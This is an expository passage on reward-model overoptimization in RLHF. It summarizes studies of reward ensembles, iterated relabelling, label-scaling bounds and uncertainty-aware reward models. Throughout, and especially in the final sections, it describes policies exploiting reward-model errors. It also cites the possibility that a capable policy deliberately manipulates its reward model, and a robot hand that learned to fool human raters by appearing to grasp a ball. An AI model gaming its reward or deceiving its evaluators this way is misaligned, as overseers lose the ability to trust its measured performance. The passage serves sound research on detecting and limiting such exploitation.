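### Ensembles and the lower confidence bound

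Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried two pessimistic ways of combining the scores. One takes the lowest of the five. The other subtracts a multiple of their variance from the average:

$$\bar r(y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(y)\big].$$

For example, suppose answer A gets scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, while answer B gets 4.0 from one model and 0.5 from each of the others. B has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0. But with $\lambda=0.5$, B's score falls to 0.22 and A's hardly changes. A also has the higher minimum, 0.9 against 0.5, so both pessimistic rules choose A.

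The second rule resembles a lower confidence bound, with the variance in place of the standard error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists both ensembles and confidence bounds as remedies for the same problem. As an infill criterion for minimization, however, the bound favours uncertain designs, whereas subtracting the uncertainty from a reward that is being maximized steers the policy away from unfamiliar answers. The rule is closer to the safety margins on constraints and the pessimistic ensembles in Design-Bench.

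Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In half of the experiment they reversed 25% of the labels, because human labelers often disagree. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline under either pessimistic rule. The final score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With plain averaging, the gold score did decline when the labels were noisy.

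In reinforcement learning, which can move the policy much further, pessimism reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Combining pessimism with a divergence penalty weighted at 0.01 prevented the decline with no noticeable loss of performance. The penalty alone, used with a single reward model, needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and performance suffered significantly.

Training an ensemble takes more memory and computation than training a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three output layers instead of three complete networks and obtained similar gold scores.

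Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce the failure but don't eliminate it. Their ensembles did better when the members were pretrained from different seeds than when they differed only in the final training on comparisons. Even separately pretrained members shared some errors, which the policy could still exploit. Coste and colleagues' reward models differed only in the final training, so they probably shared more errors. Their gold model would not have revealed an error it shared with all five proxies.

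### New labels and infill points

The counterpart of adding infill points is to have people judge the optimized policy's answers and then retrain the reward model on their judgments. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020. The data for their final reward model included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries written by policies trained against the previous reward model.

Gao and colleagues used their second curve to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the constants don't change, the final gold score is

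$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k .$$

The last term, the gain from relabelling, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Relabelling does not change the $\alpha$ term, so by this formula it does not reduce the optimizer's curse.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers used the labels to retrain a small reward model, then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it. After the first round, the gold score became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, though it still declined somewhat. Most of the improvement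 had come by the third round.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. With a larger reward model, taking the lowest score across the reward models from all rounds worked almost as well as training on all the labels.

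Engineers usually continue from the best design so far, but the equivalent was risky here. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous policy, it could not recover from its earlier over-optimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Restarting each round from the initial policy, with labels sampled the same way, brought improvement every time. Heavy optimization had left the continued policy with too little variety in its answers to find better ones. Engineers avoid this problem by keeping the best verified design and discarding the rest.

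The new labels also carry less information than a deterministic simulation, which gives an exact value. A human comparison shows only which of two answers one person preferred, and retraining on it may not fully correct the reward model's score for either. Wolf and colleagues also had the gold model label the policy's ordinary answers rather than those the reward model was most uncertain about. This is closer to repeatedly testing the surrogate's optimum than to expected improvement.

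### How much optimization the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far to optimize with a given number of labels. They treat training as a choice among answers whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the data contain $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, they prove that the average true gain is at most

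$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The first limit comes from the divergence. For any positive $t$, the gain can't exceed $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and minimizing over $t$ gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the quality of any others, so even with perfect labels, the gain can't exceed the expected lead of the best relevant answer among those $2M$.

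By this bound, labels have sharply diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. The bound also suggests letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. A larger budget can't raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on labels with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score in best-of-$n$ selection with up to 8,192 answers. With noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. The same curve also fitted well when simulated noise reversed about a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain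 than the diminishing returns. They have not yet tested the result with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Other recent work tries to identify unreliable scores during training. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes using those estimates to penalize uncertain answers or leave them out. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses conformal prediction to estimate each score's uncertainty and gives unreliable scores less weight. It adapts a training method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If three answers score 1 and one scores 5 by mistake, the ordinary method strongly reinforces the mistake. The paper reports better calibration and less exploitation on three data sets. As in engineering, though, calibration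 on past answers may not hold for the answers an optimized policy produces.

### Where the parallel weakens

Aouad and colleagues reduce reward optimization to picking the best of many random values from noisy comparisons. This is close to the calculation behind the optimizer's curse, and it would apply equally well to an engineer's candidate designs. Gao and colleagues also use that calculation, but they stress what it leaves out, including errors in human judgment and the possibility that a capable policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. They did not expect their own models to be capable of this, but they warn that the fitted curves may not hold for later models that are.

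An engineer chooses one design and can verify it before building it, but a policy is a probability distribution over answers, and after its release it will produce answers that nobody has checked. Its average score can also rise even when some answers get much worse. If 99% of answers improve by 1 point and 1% get worse by 20, the average rises by 0.79.

A trust-region algorithm can check a step with one run of a deterministic simulation. Checking a training step against people is also possible, but it takes many judgments because people often disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If people prefer the new policy's answers 55% of the time, about 400 comparisons give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, barely enough to tell 55% from 50%.

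The gold model in most of these experiments is also a learned surrogate. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored that higher, at 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results could differ from those with real people if the gold model and the proxies share errors. This makes Stiennon and colleagues' experiment important, because people judged the summaries and the same decline appeared.

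People can also be misled. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels of the same kind would reinforce that behaviour. The nearest equivalent of an engineer's physical test is a more careful judge. In a project before Stiennon and colleagues', labelers had rated the summaries highly. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the summaries, which they thought were fairly poor.
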